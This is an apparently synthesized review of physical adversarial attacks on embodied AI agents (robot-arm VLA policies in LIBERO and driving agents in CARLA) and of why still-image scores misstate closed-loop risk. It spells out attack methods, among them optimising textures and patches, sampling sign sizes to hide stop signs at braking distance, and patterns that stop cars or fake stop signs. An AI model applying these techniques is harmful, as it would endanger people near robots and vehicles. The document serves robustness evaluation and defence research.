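# Testing embodied AI agents in 3D simulation against attacks with physical objects

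## Agents, simulators and attackers who place objects

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated 3D world, such as a robot arm, a drone, a self-driving car or a household assistant that navigates between rooms. Most embodied agents depend on cameras, so an attacker can cause an agent to move wrongly without breaking into its computer, for example by putting a printed pattern on a bowl or a sticker on a road sign. Much of the research on this threat uses 3D simulators, where crashes do no physical damage and researchers can run the same scene hundreds of times.

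Earlier work on such patterns mostly tested image-recognition models on photographs. Unlike those models, an embodied agent moves, and its movements help determine what it sees next. Scores on still images may therefore understate the danger to such an agent, though the evidence is mixed.

### The loop of observing and acting

A robot arm at a table might be told to put a bowl on a plate. A camera photographs the table, and the arm's policy, the model that turns an agent's observations and instruction into its next action, outputs a small movement of the gripper, such as two centimetres towards the bowl. After the arm moves, the camera takes another picture, in which the gripper is closer and hides part of the bowl, and the policy computes the next movement from that. This repeats until the bowl rests on the plate or time runs out. One complete attempt, from the starting state to success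 or failure, is called a rollout. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on robot arms, notes that even a simple task takes hundreds of frames.

In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of robot policies, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the observation at time $t$ as $o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$, where $I_t$ is the camera images, $\ell_t$ is the instruction, and $q_t$ is the robot's sensed joint positions. The policy $\pi$ maps $o_t$ to an action $a_t$, which changes the scene that the cameras capture in $I_{t+1}$. If a strange pattern on a bowl pushes the gripper three centimetres too far left at one step, the next image shows the gripper in the wrong place. The policy may then correct the error, or it may drift further because the new view is unlike anything in its training data.

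In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change the scene and its later observations. A still-image test scores a model on fixed images, such as photographs or frames recorded from an earlier rollout, so the model's outputs cannot affect which image comes next or what it shows.

### What a simulator supplies

A simulator for a closed-loop test needs a physics engine to compute how bodies move when forces act on them, a renderer to draw what the camera would record, and a task check to compare the true positions of objects with the goal.

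The bowl and the plate come from LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study whether a robot can keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and sorted the tasks into suites. All ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial require the arm to put a bowl on a plate, but the table holds two identical bowls and only their location shows which is the right one. LIBERO-Object changes the object to pick up from task to task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout and changes the goal. The remaining hundred tasks mix these demands, and the ten longest form LIBERO-Long. The goal of each task is a logical statement such as On(A, B) or Open(X), and the rollout ends when every part of it is true. LIBERO runs on MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine that also renders the scene.

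Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's 50 human demonstrations per task and then run it from a fixed set of starting states. Several models now succeed in about 97% of rollouts or more, according to *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026). But Kadam and Parsa report that π0's success rate fell from above 90% to zero when testers moved the objects slightly away from their training positions. Researchers who study attacks in LIBERO therefore need to test an ordinary change of comparable size as a control before they can attribute a failure to the attacker's pattern.

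The usual simulator for driving is CARLA, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built on the Unreal game engine. A server runs the physics and renders the streets. The driving agent connects as a client, receives sensor readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. CARLA also records collision impacts, how much of the car overlaps the wrong lane or the pavement, the speed limit and the state of the traffic lights. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard research platform.

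AirSim is a similar simulator for drones and also runs on Unreal. In the design of Shah, Dey and colleagues (2017), the flight controller sends motor signals to a model of the vehicle, which converts them into thrust and torque. A physics engine that can update a thousand times a second then adds gravity and drag and computes the drone's next position. When the drone hits something, Unreal supplies the point and depth of impact. Habitat simulates building interiors. Kadam and Parsa list it as the setting of two common tests in which an agent follows written directions and moves freely instead of between fixed points on a map.

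### Vision-language-action models

Most policies in recent robot-arm studies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Google introduced the term VLA in 2023 with RT-2, a model that wrote its movements as text tokens.

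OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations. It takes a single third-person image and an instruction, and outputs seven numbers that specify the gripper's next movement, each chosen from 256 possible values. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that the model produces about six actions a second on one consumer graphics card. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a faster descendant, OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values for several steps at a time. Kadam and Parsa report an average LIBERO success rate of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, against 76.5% for the original.

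The company Physical Intelligence makes the other two models, π0 (read "pi-zero") and π0.5. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) introduced π0, which takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and outputs the next 50 actions at once. It can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. π0.5 first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes movements from that subtask and the current observation. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) used it to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data.

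These designs use new camera images at different rates. OpenVLA computes each action from a new image. A robot that carried out a whole chunk of 50 actions, at 50 per second, before looking again would act on one image for a full second. A single misleading image could then affect more of the robot's movement, though the attacker would also have fewer chances to mislead it.

OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are not the newest models of their kind. Physical Intelligence offers its latest models through a hosted service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). General-purpose models now control robots too. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) uses an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 simulated tasks, and Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 models move robot arms by writing and running control code. But the household-task report finds that π0.5 is still widely used as a base for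 fine-tuning. All three older models also have public weights, which an attacker or researcher needs to compute a pattern against a model's internals.

### What the attacker may do

The attacker may repaint an object in the scene, add an object or put up a sign, but may not alter the policy's weights, its instruction or its sensor signal. In the example of the bowl on the table, the attacker could print a new glaze on the bowl or leave a patterned card next to the plate, but could not intervene after that. The change reaches the policy only through the camera, at whatever distance and angle the rollout produces, and the gripper may block the view of it at a critical moment.

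Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's internal parameters but not change them, and can calculate how each small change in the input shifts the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters, and may instead build the pattern against a different model and hope that it also works on the target. This is called transfer, and the term also applies when a pattern made for one task or renderer is used on another.

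These limits rule out many of the attacks that security researchers use on embodied agents. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) surveys attacks on navigating agents, many of which require more than changing the scene. One adds the same pixel changes to every frame, so the attacker must control the image after the camera captures it, though the survey classes this as a physical attack. Others can corrupt the image with electromagnetic signals or lasers. A backdoor attack may use something in the scene as a hidden trigger, but the attacker must first tamper with the model to make it respond to that trigger. Jailbreaks and other harmful instructions work through language and leave the scene unchanged.

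### From altered pictures to altered objects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. The idea took hold in 2013 with digital pictures, where changes too small for a person to notice were enough to flip the label. For a model $F_\theta$, an image $I$ and its correct label $y$, the attacker looks for an altered image $I^{adv}$ such that

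$$F_\theta(I^{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \lVert I - I^{adv} \rVert < \epsilon .$$

The second condition keeps the change smaller than a budget $\epsilon$.

An attacker who only places objects has no access to $I$. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, which they present as the first study of attacks on such agents, rewrote the problem accordingly. The image at time $t$ becomes a rendering $I_t = R(x, c_t)$, where $x$ is the object, $R$ the renderer and $c_t$ the conditions of that moment, such as camera position and lighting. For an object whose paint stays the same throughout the rollout, the attacker now needs

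$$F_\theta(R(x^{adv}, c_t)) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \lVert x - x^{adv} \rVert < \epsilon$$

over the time steps that matter. One change to $x$ has to serve for every $c_t$. The formula leaves implicit where $c_t$ comes from. In a closed-loop test it depends on the actions before it, and those depend on earlier pictures of the same altered object. For a navigating agent it is the camera that moves. OpenVLA's third-person camera stands still while the bowl tilts in the gripper and the arm passes in front of it, which changes the picture just as surely.

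Early attempts to carry adversarial examples into the physical world ran into this problem of changing conditions. Printed examples survived a phone photograph taken nearly head-on, then failed when the angle or the light changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with expectation over transformations: they optimised one pattern over many sampled viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions at once. If $g$ is a randomly drawn transformation, $x'$ the altered pattern and $y_{adv}$ the label the attacker wants, the method maximises

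$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid g(x')) - \lambda\, d(g(x'), g(x))\big].$$

The first term rewards the wrong label, averaged over all the draws. The second penalises visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In 3D, $g$ renders the object in a random pose. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses. For each batch, they measured how each point of the surface pattern affected the classifier's output and adjusted the pattern, then repeated the process with at least eight new poses in the next batch.

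That measurement requires a differentiable renderer, software that generates images and can compute how a small change to an object's surface changes the image. MuJoCo cannot compute this, so Chen and colleagues compute their patterns in a second renderer and then apply them in MuJoCo.

Attackers use two main kinds of pattern. An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern optimised to mislead a model. Wang and colleagues trace it to 2017, when researchers produced patches meant to work in any scene. By the following year, others had altered stop signs so that an object detector misread them. A patch is easy to print and stick on, but it looks narrower as the camera moves to the side and cannot be seen from behind. An adversarial texture covers the surface of a 3D object, so it stays visible from many sides, but the attacker has to repaint or replace the object.

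An attack can also be untargeted, meaning it aims to cause any error, or targeted, meaning it aims to cause a particular one. The target is a label when the victim is a classifier, but for a robot arm Chen and colleagues define it as a sequence of movements. Their untargeted textures push the policy's actions away from those it would take with the clean object, while their targeted textures pull the actions towards a path the attacker chooses, such as one to a different spot on the table.

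### Counting successes and failures

Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier output "rifle" for 82 photographs, another wrong label for 16, and "turtle" for two. The attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met, is 82% for the targeted goal ("rifle") and 98% for the untargeted goal (any wrong label). For their baseball, with espresso as the target, the rates are 59% and 90%. Each case here is one image, and nothing in the experiment acted on the label. In a study of moving agents, each case may instead be a whole rollout.

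Robot-arm studies mostly report the task failure rate, the share of rollouts in which the agent does not complete its assigned task. Chen and colleagues run each LIBERO task 50 times. Without an attack, OpenVLA fails 15.6% of their LIBERO-Spatial rollouts and 45.4% of their LIBERO-Long rollouts, so a 60% failure rate under attack would mean a large effect on the first suite and a modest one on the second. A failed task also does not show that a targeted attack succeeded, because the arm may fail to put the bowl on the plate and still not go where the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues therefore separately measure the distance between the policy's actions and those the attacker intended.

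A system-level violation is harm or rule-breaking by the whole agent, such as a collision or a missed stop, as opposed to an error in one component. An agent can fail its task without committing a violation, as when a robot arm freezes above a table and harms no one. It can also complete its task despite breaking rules. In the first CARLA experiments, a drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues let the agents ignore speed limits and traffic lights.

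## Why a score on still images can differ from the risk to an agent

A still-image score is an average over images, while the risk to an agent is the chance that a whole rollout ends in a failed task or a system-level violation. To estimate the risk from the score, a researcher has to make assumptions about how many decisions a rollout contains, how an error affects later decisions, which views of the altered object the camera gets, and how the rest of the agent handles a wrong output. Long rollouts and lasting errors raise the risk relative to the score, and changing views and error-tolerant software lower it.

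### Repeated exposure

Suppose an altered bowl causes an error in 2% of a robot arm's decisions, each independent of the others, and any single error ruins the rollout, perhaps because the gripper knocks the bowl to the floor. The arm gets through one decision safely with probability 0.98 and through 200 decisions with probability $0.98^{200}$. The share of ruined rollouts is then

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98.$$

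In a still-image test on frames from those rollouts, the attack would succeed on 2% of images, even though the agent failed its task in 98% of the rollouts.

The estimated failure rate depends on how often the arm recovers from errors and how many decisions it makes. If the arm recovers from nine errors in ten, the rate of ruinous errors drops to 0.2% per decision and the failure rate to 33%. If π0 carried out each chunk of 50 actions in full, it would make only four decisions in 200 actions. With a 2% chance of a ruinous error at each decision, it would fail about 8% of the time.

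### Drift into unfamiliar states

One error can also lead to more by taking the robot into states that its training data doesn't cover. Most robot policies learn to reproduce the actions in expert demonstrations (imitation learning), and those demonstrations cover only the states the expert reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss in performance grows at most with the square of the rollout's length.

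Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert and $\epsilon$ the probability that $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. Then

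$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

For $T = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost can reach 40, a fifth of the largest possible total. If errors had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most $T\epsilon = 0.2$.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the agent is lost from then on, it pays for all $T-t+1$ remaining steps, so the expected extra cost is

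$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1} \leq \min\{T,\; T^2\epsilon\}.$$

With the same numbers, the sum on the left is 18.8, because about 18% of rollouts contain an error and those lose about 104 steps each on average. So even an agent that never recovers loses, on average, less than half of the upper bound of 40 steps.

The 40 is an upper bound, so the actual extra cost may be lower. On some problems the extra cost does grow with $T^2$, so tightening the bound requires further assumptions. Ross and colleagues tighten it for cases where recovery is possible. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 5$, the bound falls from 40 to 1. But $\epsilon$ must now be the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, which can't be measured on frames recorded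 from another agent's rollouts.

The theorem was written for a learner and an expert, but its algebra holds for any two policies, so it also covers attacks. Let $\pi^*$ be a robot's policy acting on a clean bowl and $\pi$ the same policy acting on an altered one. Then $\epsilon$ is the share of frames from clean rollouts in which the altered bowl would change the action, which a still-image test can measure. An attack with an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 could be harmless, or it could make the robot lose 40 steps out of 200. Scores on recorded frames can even rank attacks in the wrong order. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one scene in which three digital perturbations matched the attacker's desired actions more closely on recorded frames than a fourth did, yet only the fourth succeeded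 in a rollout.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that, for a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows at most in proportion to $T$. Their proof assumes an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, and training that raises the probability the policy gives to the expert's actions. They also ran tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game. After they put rewards on a common scale, the gap did not widen on longer tasks. These results cover only the errors that remain after training. They don't guarantee that a policy that imitates the expert well on clean scenes will avoid the new errors an attacker creates.

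The bound is useless for a model with continuous actions, such as π0, because two continuous outputs almost never agree exactly and $\epsilon$ is therefore close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures the size of errors. It proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. In the paper's simulations, policies that execute several actions at a time, or that generate actions by gradually removing random noise, largely avoided this growth.

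In practice, robots seem to fall between runaway error and reliable recovery. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, nudged a single action in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and measured how far the disturbed rollout moved from an undisturbed copy. In a simple lifting task, with the remaining actions replayed from a demonstration, the gap clearly grew over the first eight steps for 70% of starting states. Over 24 steps, it clearly grew for only 21% and clearly shrank for none. The gap typically widened quickly and then levelled off. Giving the policy a new observation after every step rarely closed it. Goyal's nudges were random and came once per rollout, whereas an altered object can push the policy in the same direction repeatedly.

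Whether a robot recovers also depends on the kind of error and on the model. In *DyQ-VLA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a VLA model's position errors scattered around a stable average, while its rotation errors drifted steadily in one direction. Rollouts with such errors could still succeed, but took more steps. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which compared policies on a robot arm, ACT and SmolVLA seldom recovered, even though they had at least as many opportunities as the others. Two robots with the same still-image score could therefore face different risks.

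### Changing views

A still-image test overstates the risk if its images come from the views in which the pattern works best. Printed patterns often rely on fine detail, which blurs from far away because several details fall on one camera pixel. Suppose a pattern on a sign works only within a five-metre band of road. A car at 30 miles per hour crosses that band in 0.37 seconds, so a camera taking 20 frames a second records the pattern working in about seven of the some 67 frames in a 45-metre approach. A test that used only images from that band might give an attack success rate of 100%. Those seven frames could still be enough to cause an accident if they fall just where the car has to start braking.

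Changing the renderer can also weaken a pattern. In *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021) optimised textures in a simple differentiable renderer and then displayed the objects in the more realistic Unity engine. The attacks carried over only partly, so a score from the first renderer would have been too high for Unity.

### Software that absorbs errors

Driving systems do not usually act on a single frame. A tracker links detections of the same object over time, predicts where the object should be when the detector misses it, and drops it only after several misses in a row. Suppose a tracker needs six. If an altered stop sign makes the detector miss half of all frames, independently, the tracker loses the sign on a given run of six frames with probability

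$$0.5^6 \approx 0.016.$$

At a miss rate of 50%, a still-image test would give an attack success rate of 50%, but the planner would lose the sign in 1.6% of runs. At a miss rate of 90%, the planner would lose the sign in 53% of runs. The second attack scores less than twice as high on still images but is 34 times as likely to get past the tracker.

A longer approach gives the attacker more chances. At a 50% miss rate, the probability of at least one run of six misses is 12% in 20 frames and 55% in 100. Many of those losses would do no harm, since the next detection may restore the sign before the car needs to brake. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a study of attacks on driving perception, concludes that tracking makes an attack harder but carefully made patterns still succeed. VLA models have no such tracker, so this protection matters more for cars than for robot arms.

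### Errors that come in clusters

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the result in each frame is independent of the others. Consecutive frames show the same pattern from nearly the same place, so if it works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed printed stop signs and noticed that the detector's ordinary mistakes were fairly random, while those caused by the patterns were consistent.

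The table uses the average error rates from the examples above and changes only how the errors cluster. In the middle row, frames are grouped into blocks of 20, and the frames in each block are either all right or all wrong.

| How errors cluster | Rollouts with at least one error in 200 decisions (2% average error rate) | Runs of six frames that are all misses (50% average miss rate) |
|---|---|---|
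| Independent | 98% | 1.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 18% | 44% |
| Whole rollout right or wrong | 2% | 50% |

Clustering reduces the danger from repeated exposure because the errors fall in fewer rollouts. But it increases the danger for a tracker, which handles scattered misses well but long gaps badly. The still-image score is the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to tell which row applies.

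Simulations can also assume that a detector's misses are independent of each other. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often detectors found altered stop signs at each distance. Their driving simulator then dropped detections at random to match those rates. None of the published attacks they tested made the simulated car run a stop sign. But random dropping makes misses independent within each distance band. If real misses cluster, the gaps between detections would be longer than in the simulation.

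### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

In July 2017, when physical attacks were new, researchers argued about how changes in viewpoint affect them. Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car and altered 100 of them with three standard methods to mislead YOLO, a widely used object detector. None of the methods optimised a pattern over several viewpoints. The team cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

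At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the pattern had almost no effect. But one set of patterns with a coarser texture, built against a traffic-sign classifier, worked better from further away. With these patterns, the detection rate fell from 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres to 23% of it at 1.5 metres.

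Lu and colleagues also fixed printed posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. In one drive the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore brief errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They also asked whether anyone could make a pattern that fools a detector under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

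The experiment was a fair test of the methods of its day, but it is weak evidence of safety. YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for the patterns to prevent. The researchers also reported that much of their attack targeted parts of YOLO's output unrelated to recognising a stop sign.

Athalye and colleagues replied the same month. They accepted the finding about standard patterns but showed that expectation over transformations could overcome the limitation. Besides the printed turtle and baseball, they tested 200 simulated objects, made from ten 3D models with 20 target labels each, and rendered every object in 100 random poses. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4% of poses and the correct label in 1.1%. Results varied widely between objects, and a few produced the attacker's label far less often than average. For 1,000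 flat images, the average success rate over random rotations, rescalings and other changes was 96.4%.

These results are much stronger evidence about viewing angle than about distance. The simulated objects could take any orientation, but the camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a ratio of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. The method also gives no guarantee for views outside the range it samples, and a wider range generally requires a more visible pattern. In addition, the target was an image classifier, which only has to name an object, while a detector must also find it in the scene.

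*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017), by three of the stop-sign study's four authors, closed much of that last gap. It presented patterns that fooled both YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, across whole video sequences and as physical objects, though the changes had to be large. None of the three papers used a model's output to steer or brake a car, so they did not test the majority-vote argument.

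## Driving studies that compare detection errors with what the car does

Researchers have to connect a detector to a tracker, a planner and brakes to find out whether the detector's brief errors would change what a car does. Wang and colleagues did this in their 2023 study of stop signs.

### Published attacks on stop signs

The study covered five pairings of a detector with one of three published attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) or FTE (2022). No source code was available, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and FTE and used sign images supplied by SIB's creators. They printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4. They then split the approach into nine distance bands, most 5 metres long, and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames.

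These miss rates set how often the driving simulator, SVL, dropped its own detections of the sign. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from the open-source system OpenPilot. The test is partly closed-loop because the car's braking changes its distance from the sign, which changes the next miss rate. But no detector processed the simulated street, so the car's movement could never give a detector a view that was missing from the footage.

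The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine bands. The averages for clean (unaltered) signs come from the study's detection rates.

| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
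| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues report the first column as the attack success rate per image. Much of that rate is not due to the attacks. YOLOv2 detected no clean signs beyond 20 metres, yet the five bands beyond that distance count as almost complete successes for RP2. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

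The last column covers speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At 6 m/s², that is about 10, 15 and 20 metres for the three speeds. YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so at 30 mph the tracker was tracking the sign early enough for the car to stop. A tracker that drops an object only after six misses in a row would almost never lose the sign at that detection rate.

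Gentler braking changes the result. When Wang and colleagues set the car to brake at 3.4 m/s², it needed about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and FTE hid the sign from YOLOv5 in nearly every frame at that range. The car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system, which drops an object after five misses. However, Wang and colleagues list no gentle-braking runs with a clean sign, and YOLOv5 found even clean signs in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so some of these violations might have happened without the pattern.

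### Training a pattern for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then asked why the published patterns worked poorly at the critical distances. The attacks used expectation over transformations and drew the sign's size in the image uniformly from a range, but the sizes are not uniformly distributed when a car actually approaches a sign.

Let $L$ be the width of the sign, $D$ its distance, $f$ the camera's focal length and $s$ the width of the sign in the image. In a pinhole camera, similar triangles give

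$$\frac{s}{f} = \frac{L}{D}.$$

Suppose the car starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at constant speed $v$ while the camera takes $\eta$ frames per second. After $F$ frames, the distance is $D = D_0 - vF/\eta$. Substituting $D = Lf/s$ and solving for $F$ gives

$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{Lf}{s}\right).$$

The sign grows in the image throughout the approach, so $F(s)$ is the number of frames in which its width is at most $s$. The number of frames per unit of width is the derivative,

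$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2},$$

so the probability of each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. Small images dominate because a distant sign grows slowly and a nearby one grows fast. If the width runs from 30 to 416 pixels, half of the frames show a sign narrower than 56 pixels. Uniform sampling would give those sizes only 7% of the training images.

The first change was to sample sign sizes $s$ in proportion to $1/s^2$. The second was to train only on distances between the car's braking point and the furthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign, because at closer range the car can't stop in time anyway and at longer range there is no detection to suppress. In a purely simulated test of RP2, a pattern trained on sign widths from 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres but in no more than 1% between 10 and 20 metres. A pattern trained on widths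 from 30 to 100 pixels hid it in 68% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and 81% between 15 and 20 metres.

Wang and colleagues printed new signs with both changes and filmed them again. They compared six combinations of attack and speed in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. With both changes, the share of runs with a violation rose from zero to an average of 72%, compared with 20% for the first change alone and 28% for the second alone. The attacks worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to brake further from the sign, where the patterns are more effective. With FTE and YOLOv5, the car ran the sign in 100% of runs at 35 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 10% at 25 mph. The 25 mph result required an extra adjustment to make the pattern smoother.

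The average miss rates rose much less, by 17 to 21 percentage points. The improved FTE pattern caused a violation in every run at 35 mph, yet its average miss rate (62.3%) was lower than that of the original RP2 pattern (71.2%), which caused none.

### Pedestrians in patterned T-shirts

The same researchers also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. This time they added the pattern digitally to real footage instead of filming a printed shirt, so the miss rates don't account for the effectiveness the pattern loses when printed. Across three detectors and three speeds, the original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs, compared with 82% for the version with both changes.

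With YOLOv5, the average miss rate over the nine distance bands barely changed, from 53.1% for the original shirt to 55.9% for the improved one, but collisions rose from 7 of 30 runs to 24 of 30. The improved pattern raised the miss rate between 10 and 35 metres and lowered it elsewhere, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

The zero for stop signs is therefore a poor guide to physical attacks in general. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites it to show that a miss rate above 70% can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, and argues for closed-loop tests on hardware. The T-shirt results also support such tests, because they show that a similar average can hide a large danger.

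### Agents that drive directly from camera images

Many research agents have no separate object detector. A single neural network takes the camera image and outputs either driving commands or waypoints (a short list of positions for the car to pass through). Conventional control code turns the waypoints into steering and throttle.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that began in 2019. TCP and NEAT follow waypoints, while Rails outputs commands. The researchers placed patterns on the road in CARLA and let the agents drive through the altered scene with their original code, so the test is fully closed-loop. The attacker has white-box access to the network but knows nothing about the control code.

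To build a pattern, they drove each agent through the chosen location several times and inserted the pattern into the recorded images at the correct size and angle. One set of patterns was meant to stop the car. If $(x_i, y_i)$ are the waypoints measured from the car, the attack on TCP and NEAT minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert (x_i, y_i) \rVert^2,$$

which pulls all the waypoints towards the car's own position. The attack on Rails instead maximises the brake command. A single pattern of 4 square metres stopped each of the three agents on a straight road, and none of them completed the route. TCP stopped in all three repeat trials. It kept driving past a random pattern, and past one optimised without correcting for how CARLA displays colours and resolution.

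CARLA's daylight washed out the patterns, so Wong and colleagues turned off lighting effects on them. Their stopping attack might therefore be weaker on a sunlit road than in the simulation.

The other set of patterns was meant to make TCP and NEAT drive into the opposite lane on a straight road, or straight on at a right-hand bend. These used two patches at a time, listed at 6 square metres. They changed the direction the network predicted, but the cars stayed on course.

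Part of the reason was a GPS-based rule in TCP and NEAT. The competition gives each agent a route as a series of GPS points, and if the network's predicted waypoints lead too far from the next point, both agents steer towards that point instead. Wong and colleagues checked this by replacing the network's prediction with a constant left turn, and the cars still kept to their lanes. When they disabled TCP's rules, the patterns made it leave its lane.

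NEAT kept turning correctly even without its rules. The researchers suspect this was because of its PID controller, which calculates steering from the current error in direction, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. But the same controller did pass on the constant left turn once the rules were off, so it doesn't block every wrong prediction, and a stronger pattern might still affect the steering.

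A still-image test of the predicted direction would have counted the steering attacks as successes, even though the cars drove correctly. When the network wrongly decided to stop, the car did stop, and the study describes no rule that overrides such a decision. Wong and colleagues also calculated that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, but they tested only two locations, so the risk in the rest of the town is unknown. The rules can also cause driving errors when there is no attack.

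The study ends by proposing a second leaderboard, on which some teams would submit attacks and others would submit agents designed to withstand them. All teams would use the same scenes and scoring. This would make it easier to tell whether an attack failed because the agent was robust or just because the pattern or location was poorly chosen.

### Patterns that keep pace with the car

A pattern can also fail because the car passes it too quickly. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put patterns on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians who could walk alongside the car. The pattern looked like a red camellia but was meant to make the driving agent SimLingo report a stop sign and halt. SimLingo uses a language model to interpret camera images, and was the only one of 27 available agents that stopped correctly for stop signs.

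The researchers ran the test closed-loop in CARLA, at a junction where they had removed the real stop sign. A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never made the car stop for a nonexistent sign in ten runs. Two standing pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern, also never made it stop in ten runs. When the two walked at about the car's speed, it stopped in five of ten runs.

SimLingo falsely reported a stop sign an average of 25.8 times per run with the two standing pedestrians and 22.3 times with the two walking ones. The car never stopped with the standing pair, despite the higher number of false reports. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the walking pair kept the pattern in view for longer, which slowed the car before it reached the junction.

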